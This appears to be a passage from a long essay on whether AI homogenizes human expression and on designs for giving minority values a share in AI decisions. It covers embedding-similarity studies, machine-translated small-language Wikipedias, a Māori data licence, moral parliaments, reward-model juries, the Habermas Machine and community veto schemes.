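Trials show what can happen when researchers give people an AI and a task, but Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue more broadly in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that AI is standardizing how people write, see things and reason. They point to declining stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific papers. Researchers often test such claims by comparing the embeddings of texts from different years, much as Agarwal and colleagues compared those of essays from different groups.

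*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows how text length can distort measures of how alike people's writing is. It re-examines an earlier study by Liu, which found that conservatives' comments on a Reddit political forum became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments on another forum changed far less. To check the measure, Liu and Shu cut 20,000 long comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The writers and topics stayed the same, but average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times as large as the apparent change among conservatives.

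The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Shorter comments had raised the measured diversity, so when the shrinking stopped, people seemed to have begun to converge. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, and 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained. When they compared only comments of similar length, they could no longer detect the difference. They found the same error in reverse on two technical question-and-answer sites, where answers had grown longer after ChatGPT.

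The fault is worst with embedding models not trained to compare sentences, and in comparisons over time. Liu and Shu judged 6 of the 12 studies that followed texts over time to be at risk, compared with 4 of the other 19. They also re-measured a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers who saw an AI-generated idea produced more similar stories. The effect remained with all three embedding models they tried. Agarwal and colleagues' result is probably unaffected too, because the essays were of similar length in every group.

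Researchers sometimes correct embeddings by subtracting their average and rescaling what is left, but this common correction can also mislead. When Liu and Shu applied it to the Doshi and Hauser stories, the AI-assisted ones appeared *more* varied than the others.

After Liu and Shu accounted for length, they found a different pattern in the Reddit comments. On the conservative forum, the distance between what conservatives and liberals wrote fell by almost 90% between 2019 and 2022 and then levelled off. They don't know why, but the change came before ChatGPT.

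### Papers, code and reviews

Studies that use other measures find less convergence than the broad claim suggests. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a leading conference on how people use computers. Vocabulary widened, by 18.9% on one measure, and sentences remained as varied in length as before. But papers shared about a tenth more four-word phrases in 2021–2025 than in the previous decade. The change was probably limited because researchers take up AI at different rates and edit what it gives them.

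Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, measured something closer to cultural difference. They trained a program to guess authors' native language or national variety of English from the summaries of their papers, and tested it on 1,200 summaries from computational linguistics. With eight groups to choose from, it was right 72.8% of the time for papers published up to 2015 and 63.3% of the time for those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline had already appeared in papers from 2016 to 2022, when machine translation was improving but ChatGPT was not yet in wide use. The later decline was small enough to be due to chance.

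The program's accuracy fell especially fast for British English, which it increasingly misclassified as American. Chinese and French did not follow the general decline. The study inferred authors' backgrounds from their names and workplaces, so some labels may be wrong. When Utami and Sasano had recent models rewrite the summaries, the program's accuracy fell by more than it had over the whole period, so heavier use of AI could still speed up the trend.

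Computer code makes it easier to separate wording from substance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied entries to Kaggle data-science contests from 2019 to mid-2026. The text of the programs became more alike. For example, more contestants started their random-number generators from 42, a programmers' joke from a comic novel. But Burtch found no evidence that contestants were converging on the same approaches to the problems.

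The second finding is less secure than the first because it depends on embeddings. According to Liu and Shu, Burtch's is the only one of the 12 studies over time that subtracts the average, which can hide or reverse a real effect. Still, the number 42 is a good example of convergence that doesn't matter, since it is unrelated to what a program is for.

A change in scientists' peer reviews could matter more, because reviews help decide what gets published. By one estimate, AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for a major machine-learning conference in 2026. Abdulhai and colleagues found that scores in these reviews were a point higher on average. The reviews put less weight on whether a paper was clear and significant, and more on whether others could reproduce its results or apply its methods at scale. Of the field data, this comes closest to showing a change in active influence,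 though AI may not have caused all of it. Reviewers who let AI do the work may already have been more lenient or less interested. A reviewer can also submit an AI's judgement without coming to believe it.

### Small-language Wikipedias

In larger languages, AI mostly changes how people phrase what they were going to write anyway, but in some small languages it has produced much of the text. One example is the Wikipedia edition in Greenlandic, a language with about 57,000 speakers, which the journalist Jacob Judah described in MIT Technology Review in September 2025. When Kenneth Wehr, a German enthusiast who had studied the language, took charge of the edition around 2021, people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of its roughly 1,500 articles. A growing number came from machine translators, and one article gave the population of Canada as 41.

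Wehr deleted most of the articles but found hardly any Greenlanders who wanted to write new ones. In 2025 he asked for the Greenlandic edition to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed, partly because AI tools had often produced nonsense that misrepresented the language. Volunteers on four African-language editions described a similar problem, telling Judah that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

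Such errors can spread. For many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of text online, so developers use it to train translation systems. The systems learn the errors, and well-meaning outsiders then use these systems to write more articles. This is the same feedback loop as in the lock-in model, with almost no speakers to correct the errors.

The number of Wikipedia articles in a language is therefore a very poor sign of the language's health. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is among the largest, with about six million articles, because a Swedish programmer's bot wrote most of them. Losing an edition doesn't mean a language is dying, either. Greenlandic lost its Wikipedia, which Greenlanders had little to do with, but it is still Greenland's official language and children there still learn it at home. Faulty articles may do more damage where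 few fluent speakers are left, because learners then depend on the internet and have few people to correct what they read.

Small editions can avoid this. Inari Saami, spoken in northern Finland, has only a few hundred speakers. According to Judah, fluent speakers check the articles in its edition, which has become part of the effort to revive the language.

### A broadcaster that kept its recordings

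Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own language technology. It held decades of recordings of native speakers, far more than its staff could transcribe by hand. In 2018 it ran a competition in which more than 2,500 people read sentences aloud in Māori. In ten days they produced over 300 hours of speech with matching text, enough to train a program that turns spoken Māori into writing.

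Companies offered to pay for the recordings, but Te Hiku refused. It developed a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, under which it decides who may use the data and looks for uses that benefit Māori. It could therefore reject even a technically good project. This is a modest form of procedural standing that the contributors to most training data don't have.

The licence covers only what Te Hiku holds, and refusing to sell that archive couldn't stop companies from using Māori recordings found elsewhere. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition system trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, some of it in Māori. Members of Te Hiku called this a new form of colonization, because an outside company had used the language without asking the people it belonged to.

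The revival of Māori began decades before the technology, with preschools, schools and radio stations, so the technology should not be credited with it. Te Hiku's example mainly shows that a community can govern a record and decide how to add to it. In the gorge, the elders and their critics might keep the account of the ancestor themselves, and the river AI would have to get the current version from them.

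### From style to values

Both the trials and the field studies found that AI makes wording more alike, at least in shared phrases, computer code and descriptions of a festival, but they differ on how far the effect goes. In the trials, similarity rose within an hour. In published work, it rose slowly and had often begun rising before 2022, while the range of vocabulary stayed the same or grew.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the studies were designed. A trial typically gives everyone in a group the same tool at the same time, then collects what they write before a colleague or an editor has seen it. A conference or forum mixes heavy users, light users and people who avoid AI, which dilutes any effect. So the trials may still be right despite the field results, but they don't measure how large the effect is in ordinary life. In the analysis of WildChat conversations, it was similarly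 hard to separate changes in people from changes in who was using the site.

Neither kind of study gives much reason to infer a change in values from a change in style. Someone can accept a bland sentence about Diwali and still worship Lakshmi that evening. Priorities can also change without writing becoming more uniform. After people talked to a chatbot, their stated priorities shifted but their advice became no more alike, so comparing texts for similarity would not have revealed the shift. Comments can also grow more similar because people are discussing the same election. In the Reddit data, similarity jumped in weeks with major political news and returned to normal within about six weeks.

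Better evidence would come from what people do. Researchers could offer an AI assistant to randomly chosen villages and compare them with the others after several years. They could record who attended ceremonies, what families taught their children, and how people voted when a traditional duty required them to give up money or water. None of the trials described here followed people for longer than about three months.

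Style still matters when a practice consists partly of particular words. If an assistant helps a child in the gorge write a thank-you letter, a smoother phrase does no harm. But if it smooths the greeting to the river, or shortens the genealogy to the names most listeners recognize, it changes part of what the community hands on. Someone who knows the greeting would recognize the difference between these edits, but it would not show up in a similarity score.

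## Designs that give minority values a share in decisions

The people who would notice a shortened genealogy can act only if they have some power over the AI. Several researchers have designed systems that keep one decision-maker but divide authority within it through delegates, juries, critiques or vetoes. If such a design worked, the gorge could keep its influence without the many separate systems that other researchers recommend.

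### A parliament inside one decision-maker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 as a method for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, work out how it might run. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree on a compromise.

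In their example, Kira has to choose her dinner and divides her confidence among four moral views, which gives her a parliament of 100.

| Moral view | Delegates | Acceptable dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters too | 30 | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

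If Kira followed the view she finds most likely, she would order the pie. If she chose the dinner most likely to be acceptable, she would order the linguine, which satisfies 50 delegates. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, although only ten delegates insist on it. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the clams, but nobody strongly opposes the curry. They are judging how the bargaining would go, because the example doesn't contain enough detail to calculate the result.

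The voting method, which Newberry and Ord call proportional chances voting, gives large blocs a reason to bargain. An option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, so even a majority can gain by making a deal with a small bloc.

Suppose the valley had such a parliament, with 60 delegates for the city, 30 for the farms and 10 for the gorge. It has to decide whether to leave water in the river in spring, which only the gorge delegates want, and where to build a road. The city delegates value their preferred road at 5 points and the spring water at 1, while the gorge delegates value the spring water at 10 and the road at 1. Without a deal, the spring flow has a 10% chance. If the gorge delegates give the city delegates their 10 votes on the road, the chance of the city's preferred road rises by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 points to the city delegates. They can then give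 the gorge delegates 45 votes on the water, losing 0.45 points, and still gain overall. This raises the chance of the spring flow to 55%.

The gorge's delegates win here because they care most about something the city's delegates hardly mind losing. But numbers still matter when delegates bargain, because a larger group has more votes to trade. The farms' delegates have 30 votes on the road to offer, so they could offer more than the gorge's delegates if they wanted the water badly enough.

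Real lotteries sometimes pick an option that almost everyone dislikes. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, then choosing the option with the most votes. They admit that delegates in a real parliament would notice the deception. An AI could keep simulated delegates ignorant, but the city's real representatives would soon realize that their 60 votes could win every motion and stop offering deals. A valley that wanted the bargaining would probably have to hold a real lottery.

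A parliament can also choose compromises that an optimizer maximizing a weighted sum would not. Suppose one option scores 10 by the first theory and 1 by the second, another scores 1 and 10, and a compromise scores 5 and 5. With equal weights, the extreme options score 5.5 each and the compromise 5, and no other weights make the compromise win. Delegates who feared ending up with their worst option could agree on the compromise, and an optimizer that added the logarithms of the scores could also choose it.

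Each theory's power comes from its number of delegates, so a theory can't gain influence just by holding that everything is at stake. Newberry and Ord accept that this design has a drawback. If the parliament takes decisions one at a time, delegates can't concede a minor motion today in return for a vital one next year, so the parliament may make a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other series. Taking all decisions together would solve the problem in principle, but nobody could work out the result.

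Kira's confidence in each theory determines how many delegates it gets, but in a parliament of communities, someone would have to choose how many delegates each community gets.

### A jury of reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a three-stage design closer to how developers build language models today. It replaces the single reward model with many small ones, each fitted to one person, and takes a vote among them.

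In the first stage, a developer asks many people to compare answers and records who made each comparison. From these comparisons, the developer learns a small set of shared dimensions along which people's preferences differ. Each person's reward model is a list of weights, one for each dimension. For example, if an answer rates +2 on purity and −1 on care, someone who gives purity a weight of 1.2 and care a weight of 0.5 scores it 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9. Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights.

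In the second stage, the AI writes several candidate answers to a question. A jury of these personal models ranks the answers, and a voting rule picks the one the AI gives. Because the votes are explicit, an auditor can see how each juror ranked the answers and which rule picked the winner.

The third stage updates the jury over time. The developer periodically asks new people a small selection of the original questions and fits each person's weights on the existing dimensions. The developer then adds these people's models to the pool of jurors and, in one version, removes the oldest models. The developer can do this without retraining the AI.

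### How the voting rule chose the century

Nobody can test this with the preferences of future people, so Freedman simulated people from the past. She used six dimensions from a modern questionnaire on morality: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. She chose typical weights for people in the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Most of the simulated sixteenth-century people, for instance, put heavy weight on authority and purity and a negative weight on equality. The estimated reward models ranked 86% to 91% of pairs of answers the same way the simulated people did.

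Juries of 30 then chose among ten answers to each of three questions, on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times and applied four voting rules. Plurality counts first choices. Instant run-off repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Copeland's method picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests. Borda, which ordinary reward training resembles, favours broadly acceptable answers. The table identifies the most frequent winner by its answer number.

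| Jury | Gender equality | Marriage | Witchcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 20th century | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 21st century | 3 | 9 (Borda: 1) | 9 (Borda and Copeland: 4) |
| Mixed, by plurality or instant run-off | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixed, by Borda or Copeland | 8 | 6 | 3 |

On two of the three questions, the winning answer depended on the voting rule. The mixed jury chose the sixteenth century's answer when first choices counted most, and the twentieth's otherwise. It never chose the twenty-first century's favourite, although a third of its members came from that century. Chance also mattered, because juries drawn from the same pool often disagreed. As a result, the sixteenth century's answer on marriage won only 41% of the instant run-off votes.

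The sixteenth-century jurors probably did well under the first two rules because they thought alike. On gender equality, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.08 among the twentieth-century jurors, whose first choices were more scattered. A united minority might therefore prefer a rule that counts first choices. Freedman warns that three questions are too few for general conclusions. She also wrote the weights herself, so the results show how the method behaves rather than what people in 1550 believed.

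A more basic problem for the gorge is that a random jury of 30 people from the valley would include someone from the gorge only about 16% of the time. Freedman leaves better ways of choosing jurors to later work.

### How out of date the jury can get

If values change, a jury of people recruited over several years is always somewhat behind. Freedman calculates how far. Let δ be the most that the population's values can move in one period, and let ω be the number of periods for which a juror stays in the pool. The newest jurors are up to date, those from one period ago are at most δ behind, those from two periods ago are at most 2δ behind, and so on up to (ω − 1)δ. The average of these is

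(ω − 1)δ / 2

The distance runs from 0 to 2, where 2 means that two people's weights point in opposite directions. If values move by at most 0.02 a year, a five-year window makes the jury at most 4 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.04 out of date, and a 21-year window allows 0.2. A one-year window reduces this to zero, but with 20 recruits a year the pool would have 20 members instead of 100 or 420, and a small pool represents the population less reliably. Freedman's full bound therefore adds an error for the limited number of jurors. It also adds one for misjudging their weights.

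A small staleness figure would not reassure the people of the gorge. They are 0.6% of the valley, so if they all reversed their outlook, the valley's average would move by only about 0.012. And if they changed their minds about the clinic at a single meeting, four-fifths of their jurors in a five-year window would still hold the old view a few months later. The colonial codes of custom had the same fault, but worse, because they had no schedule for replacing anyone.

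The dimensions never change. Two plans might rate identically on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, though one leaves water for the ancestor and the other leaves it for the fish. Every juror would then score them the same, including a juror fitted to an elder. The elder's belief might show up indirectly as a high weight on purity or loyalty, but no dimension would represent it. Freedman's bound doesn't include this loss, because it measures each juror against the closest match that the fixed dimensions allow. A developer could learn the dimensions again from new data, but the design is meant to avoid that work. Even then, a method that looks for the main differences among 342,000 people might miss one that matters to 2,000.

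The AI may also have changed the new jurors' values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model people whose personal assistants learn their values and also pull them towards those learned values. Suppose a person's values change suddenly, and at each step the assistant closes a tenth of the remaining gap between what it has learned and the person's new values. After ten steps it has closed about 65% of the gap, provided the new values hold steady. In the model they don't hold steady, because the assistant keeps pulling the person back towards the old ones. Tomašev and colleagues find that a strong, unchanging pull can hold people and groups to outdated values, which a jury refreshed every year would accurately record.

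### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, revises its drafts using responses from living people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many group statements, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The predicted rankings were combined using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs. The members then ranked the best drafts themselves and criticized the winner, and the machine wrote revised statements for a final vote.

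Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a cash incentive, not professionals. Participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, people ranked revisions higher when the machine had been given their critiques than when it hadn't, so they weren't just rewarding the effort they had put into writing them.

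To measure the minority's influence, Tessler and colleagues placed every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. If the majority's average position is 0 and the minority's is 1, a statement's position on that line is the weight it gives the minority. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, so dissenters who explained what was wrong with a draft gained more influence over the text than their share of the group.

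Yet the discussions also tended to move people towards the majority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, while the minority side grew in 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A minority could therefore get a sentence into the group's statement but lose a member within the same 15 minutes. This may be ordinary persuasion, and no community lost a tradition when people changed their minds about issues such as the voting age. But for a value system with few holders, losing a member could matter more than adding a sentence to the statement.

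The measure also doesn't account for people's reasons. An elder who wants water for the ancestor and an angler who wants it for trout would be at the same point on the line, so a statement that mentioned only trout could count as giving the elder full weight. The 36% is also a share of the wording rather than of a decision, because no group's statement decided anything.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and others point out that a designer could change the machine's voting rule to amplify minorities deliberately. An earlier version of the system had tried several ways of combining approval scores, from counting everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied person. The rule is transparent, as Tessler and his colleagues note, but the participants don't control it.

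Other critics question whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues had already argued that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement would work better for the gorge than a bland agreement, but the dam's operator would still need to know how far to open the gates.

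### Agents that speak for absent people

Few people can spend an hour on every decision about a river. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, remembers the answers, and joins discussions on the user's behalf. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank those statements. Users can correct anything their agent has written or remembered, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action most likely to have misrepresented them.

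The average similarity between opinions in the same discussion was 0.745 when the agents wrote from memory and 0.649 when each agent first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Agents with longer records of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own habits caused the similarity. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but the pattern fits the lack of variety in other studies of simulated people.

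The right to correct an agent is valuable, and Freedman's jurors don't have it, but it only helps users who read the email. An elder who ignored the email for a year might find that her agent had been agreeing with the farmers.

### Rules written by the public

Collective Constitutional AI let members of the public help write the principles for training a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran the experiment in 2023, and Huang, Siddarth and colleagues published the results in 2024. About 1,000 Americans voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. The researchers turned the statements with wide support into a constitution, a list of principles, and trained a model on it. They compared this model with one trained on principles written by Anthropic.

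The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half, and the public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. This was an early demonstration that public input could change a model's training without making the model less capable.

The way statements were selected puts minorities at a disadvantage. The voters fell into two opinion groups, and the researchers kept the statements that both groups supported. This protects each group from the other's principles, but it also excludes anything that only one group believes. A principle about river ancestors would probably have failed, however sincerely its supporters held it. The participants also could not make Anthropic use the result in its products.

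In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' behaviour and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act. It changed the document to address the objections it found convincing and left the rest unchanged.

### From 634 concepts to one label

These participants lacked procedural standing. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) contrasts procedural standing with plural outputs. A system has plural outputs if it can give varied answers or match the views of different groups. In his account, people with procedural standing can challenge even the categories a system uses.

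His main example is a project to train an image generator to produce more inclusive designs for public spaces. Over two years, people from 30 community organizations came up with 634 concepts. Workshops reduced these to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants then compared pairs of images by these criteria 37,710 times. For training, the researchers used majority votes to turn the judgements into labels marking one image as better than the other.

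People preferred the trained model's images to the original model's more often than not. But many comparisons had ended in a neutral verdict, which can mean that two squares are equally good, that one is safer and the other more welcoming, or that a photograph can't settle the matter. The training labels didn't distinguish these cases. Someone whose concept was dropped when the project reduced 634 concepts to six could still compare images, but only by other people's criteria.

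Mushkani was a researcher on all three projects he analyses, including this one. He presents them as illustrations rather than proof, and his argument doesn't depend on the numbers. Any system has to simplify, and he accepts simplification when the designers explain it, keep a record of dissent and let the people affected reopen it.

He also distinguishes several powers that organizations tend to lump together as participation. The table applies them to the river.

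| Power | What the people of the gorge could do |
|---|---|
| Consultation | Tell the AI's operator about the ancestor |
| Co-design | Help decide what the AI measures, such as days with a dry riverbed |
| Delegated authority | Set the spring flow themselves, within limits |
| Veto or pause | Stop a new allocation plan |
| Appeal | Require a named official to answer an objection |
| Binding review | Prevent a plan from starting until a review is complete |

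Most of the trials above stop at consultation or co-design. An appeal also needs evidence, which the elders of the gorge might struggle to get. LaCroix points out that even when both sides can observe what an agent did, they may be unable to prove it to a court or regulator. The elders could watch the riverbed dry out and still have no way to show that the AI had ignored them. They would need access to its records and the ability to rerun a decision with the ancestor left out, to see whether the result changed.

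### Who may amend a developer's rules

The documents that shape the most widely used assistants address pluralism. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and to act in ways that people from many traditions would have reason to welcome. In its Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, OpenAI says it wants its models to be objective by default and to present the main perspectives fairly when people disagree.

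These are commitments about outputs, and each company writes and amends its own document. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, and OpenAI ran its survey, both of which are consultation in Mushkani's sense. OpenAI has also put the text of the Model Spec in the public domain. If they had the money, the people of the gorge could copy it, add the ancestor and train their own model on it, but they could not change the rules for the model everybody else in the valley was using.

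This arrangement is defensible for a chatbot because the company is responsible for its product, users can go elsewhere, and a document that a thousand groups could amend might soon contradict itself. The defence is much weaker for a system that allocates a river's water, because people who dislike its rules can't switch to another river.

### What a veto costs

A veto protects a small community more than any other design does, but it also causes the most trouble for the community's neighbours. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, any single member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. By the mid-eighteenth century, parliament could hardly pass any laws. Vetoes can block most proposals even when everyone uses them in good faith. If 20 communities each independently object to 5% of proposals, only 36% of proposals survive, and if they each object to 10%,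 only 12% survive.

A veto also protects the default, which is whatever happens when nobody agrees, so the choice of default could matter more to the gorge than the veto. If last year's allocation continues by default, and the riverbed was dry last year, the gorge's veto can block new plans but can't bring it water. If the default is a full spring flow, the farmers have to bargain.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose a veto that can't cause deadlock. They object that the Habermas Machine's voting rule can override a minority to please a slight majority. Under their standard, which adapts a 1981 idea by the economist Hervé Moulin, a group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all of them prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. To find a statement that no group can block, a program generates many candidates and picks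 voters at random, each of whom strikes out the remaining statement they like least. One statement is always left as the winner, though the result is approximate.

Chooi and colleagues tested this with simulated voters on six political topics. They scored each method by how far its chosen statement was from being safe against every group's veto, with 0 as the best score. On abortion, the veto method scored 0.0008 and the Habermas Machine's rule scored 0.0108. They also had a language model write a common-ground statement. This worked fairly well for a mixed population, but when all the voters were conservatives and the model knew only the topic, its statement on abortion scored 0.28, worse than a statement picked at random (0.18). A model's idea of common ground may fit an average population better than an unusual one.

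The size of each group's veto depends on its share of the voters. The gorge community has 0.6% of the valley's voters, so it could block only about the 0.6% of options it likes least. If each community counted equally, it could block the third it likes least. When there are only two equally weighted options, such as building a dam or not, no group smaller than half can block either. Only a stronger veto would help the community against a decision to flood the gorge. Communities could have an absolute veto over irreversible harm and use delays, appeals or proportional vetoes for everything else, but they would then argue about what counts as irreversible.

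Slow procedures can also harm people. Tessler and colleagues describe the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which officials redesigned after consulting doctors, patients and the public. Many of those groups praised the resulting ten-factor formula, but the process took 20 years, and people who needed kidneys in the meantime were still subject to the old rules. Mushkani adds that consultation can exhaust communities, especially if nobody pays them for their time.

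Vetoes can also protect harmful norms. If the senior men of a family in Khayelitsha had held a veto over changes to customary law, they could have used it to keep two girls from inheriting their father's home. Mushkani accepts that some claims should be excluded because they deny other people equal standing or basic rights. He wants whoever excludes a claim to identify it, give the reason publicly, record the dissent where that is safe, and allow an appeal. A city that wanted more water could still try to present the ancestor as a danger to public health.

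Kymlicka's later work suggests a way to limit the damage. He thought liberals could often support protecting a group from outsiders' decisions, but generally should not support letting a group restrict its own members. If a veto over the gorge followed this distinction, the elders could use it to block a dam the city wanted to build, but not to stop a niece from asking an independent body for the clinic's water.
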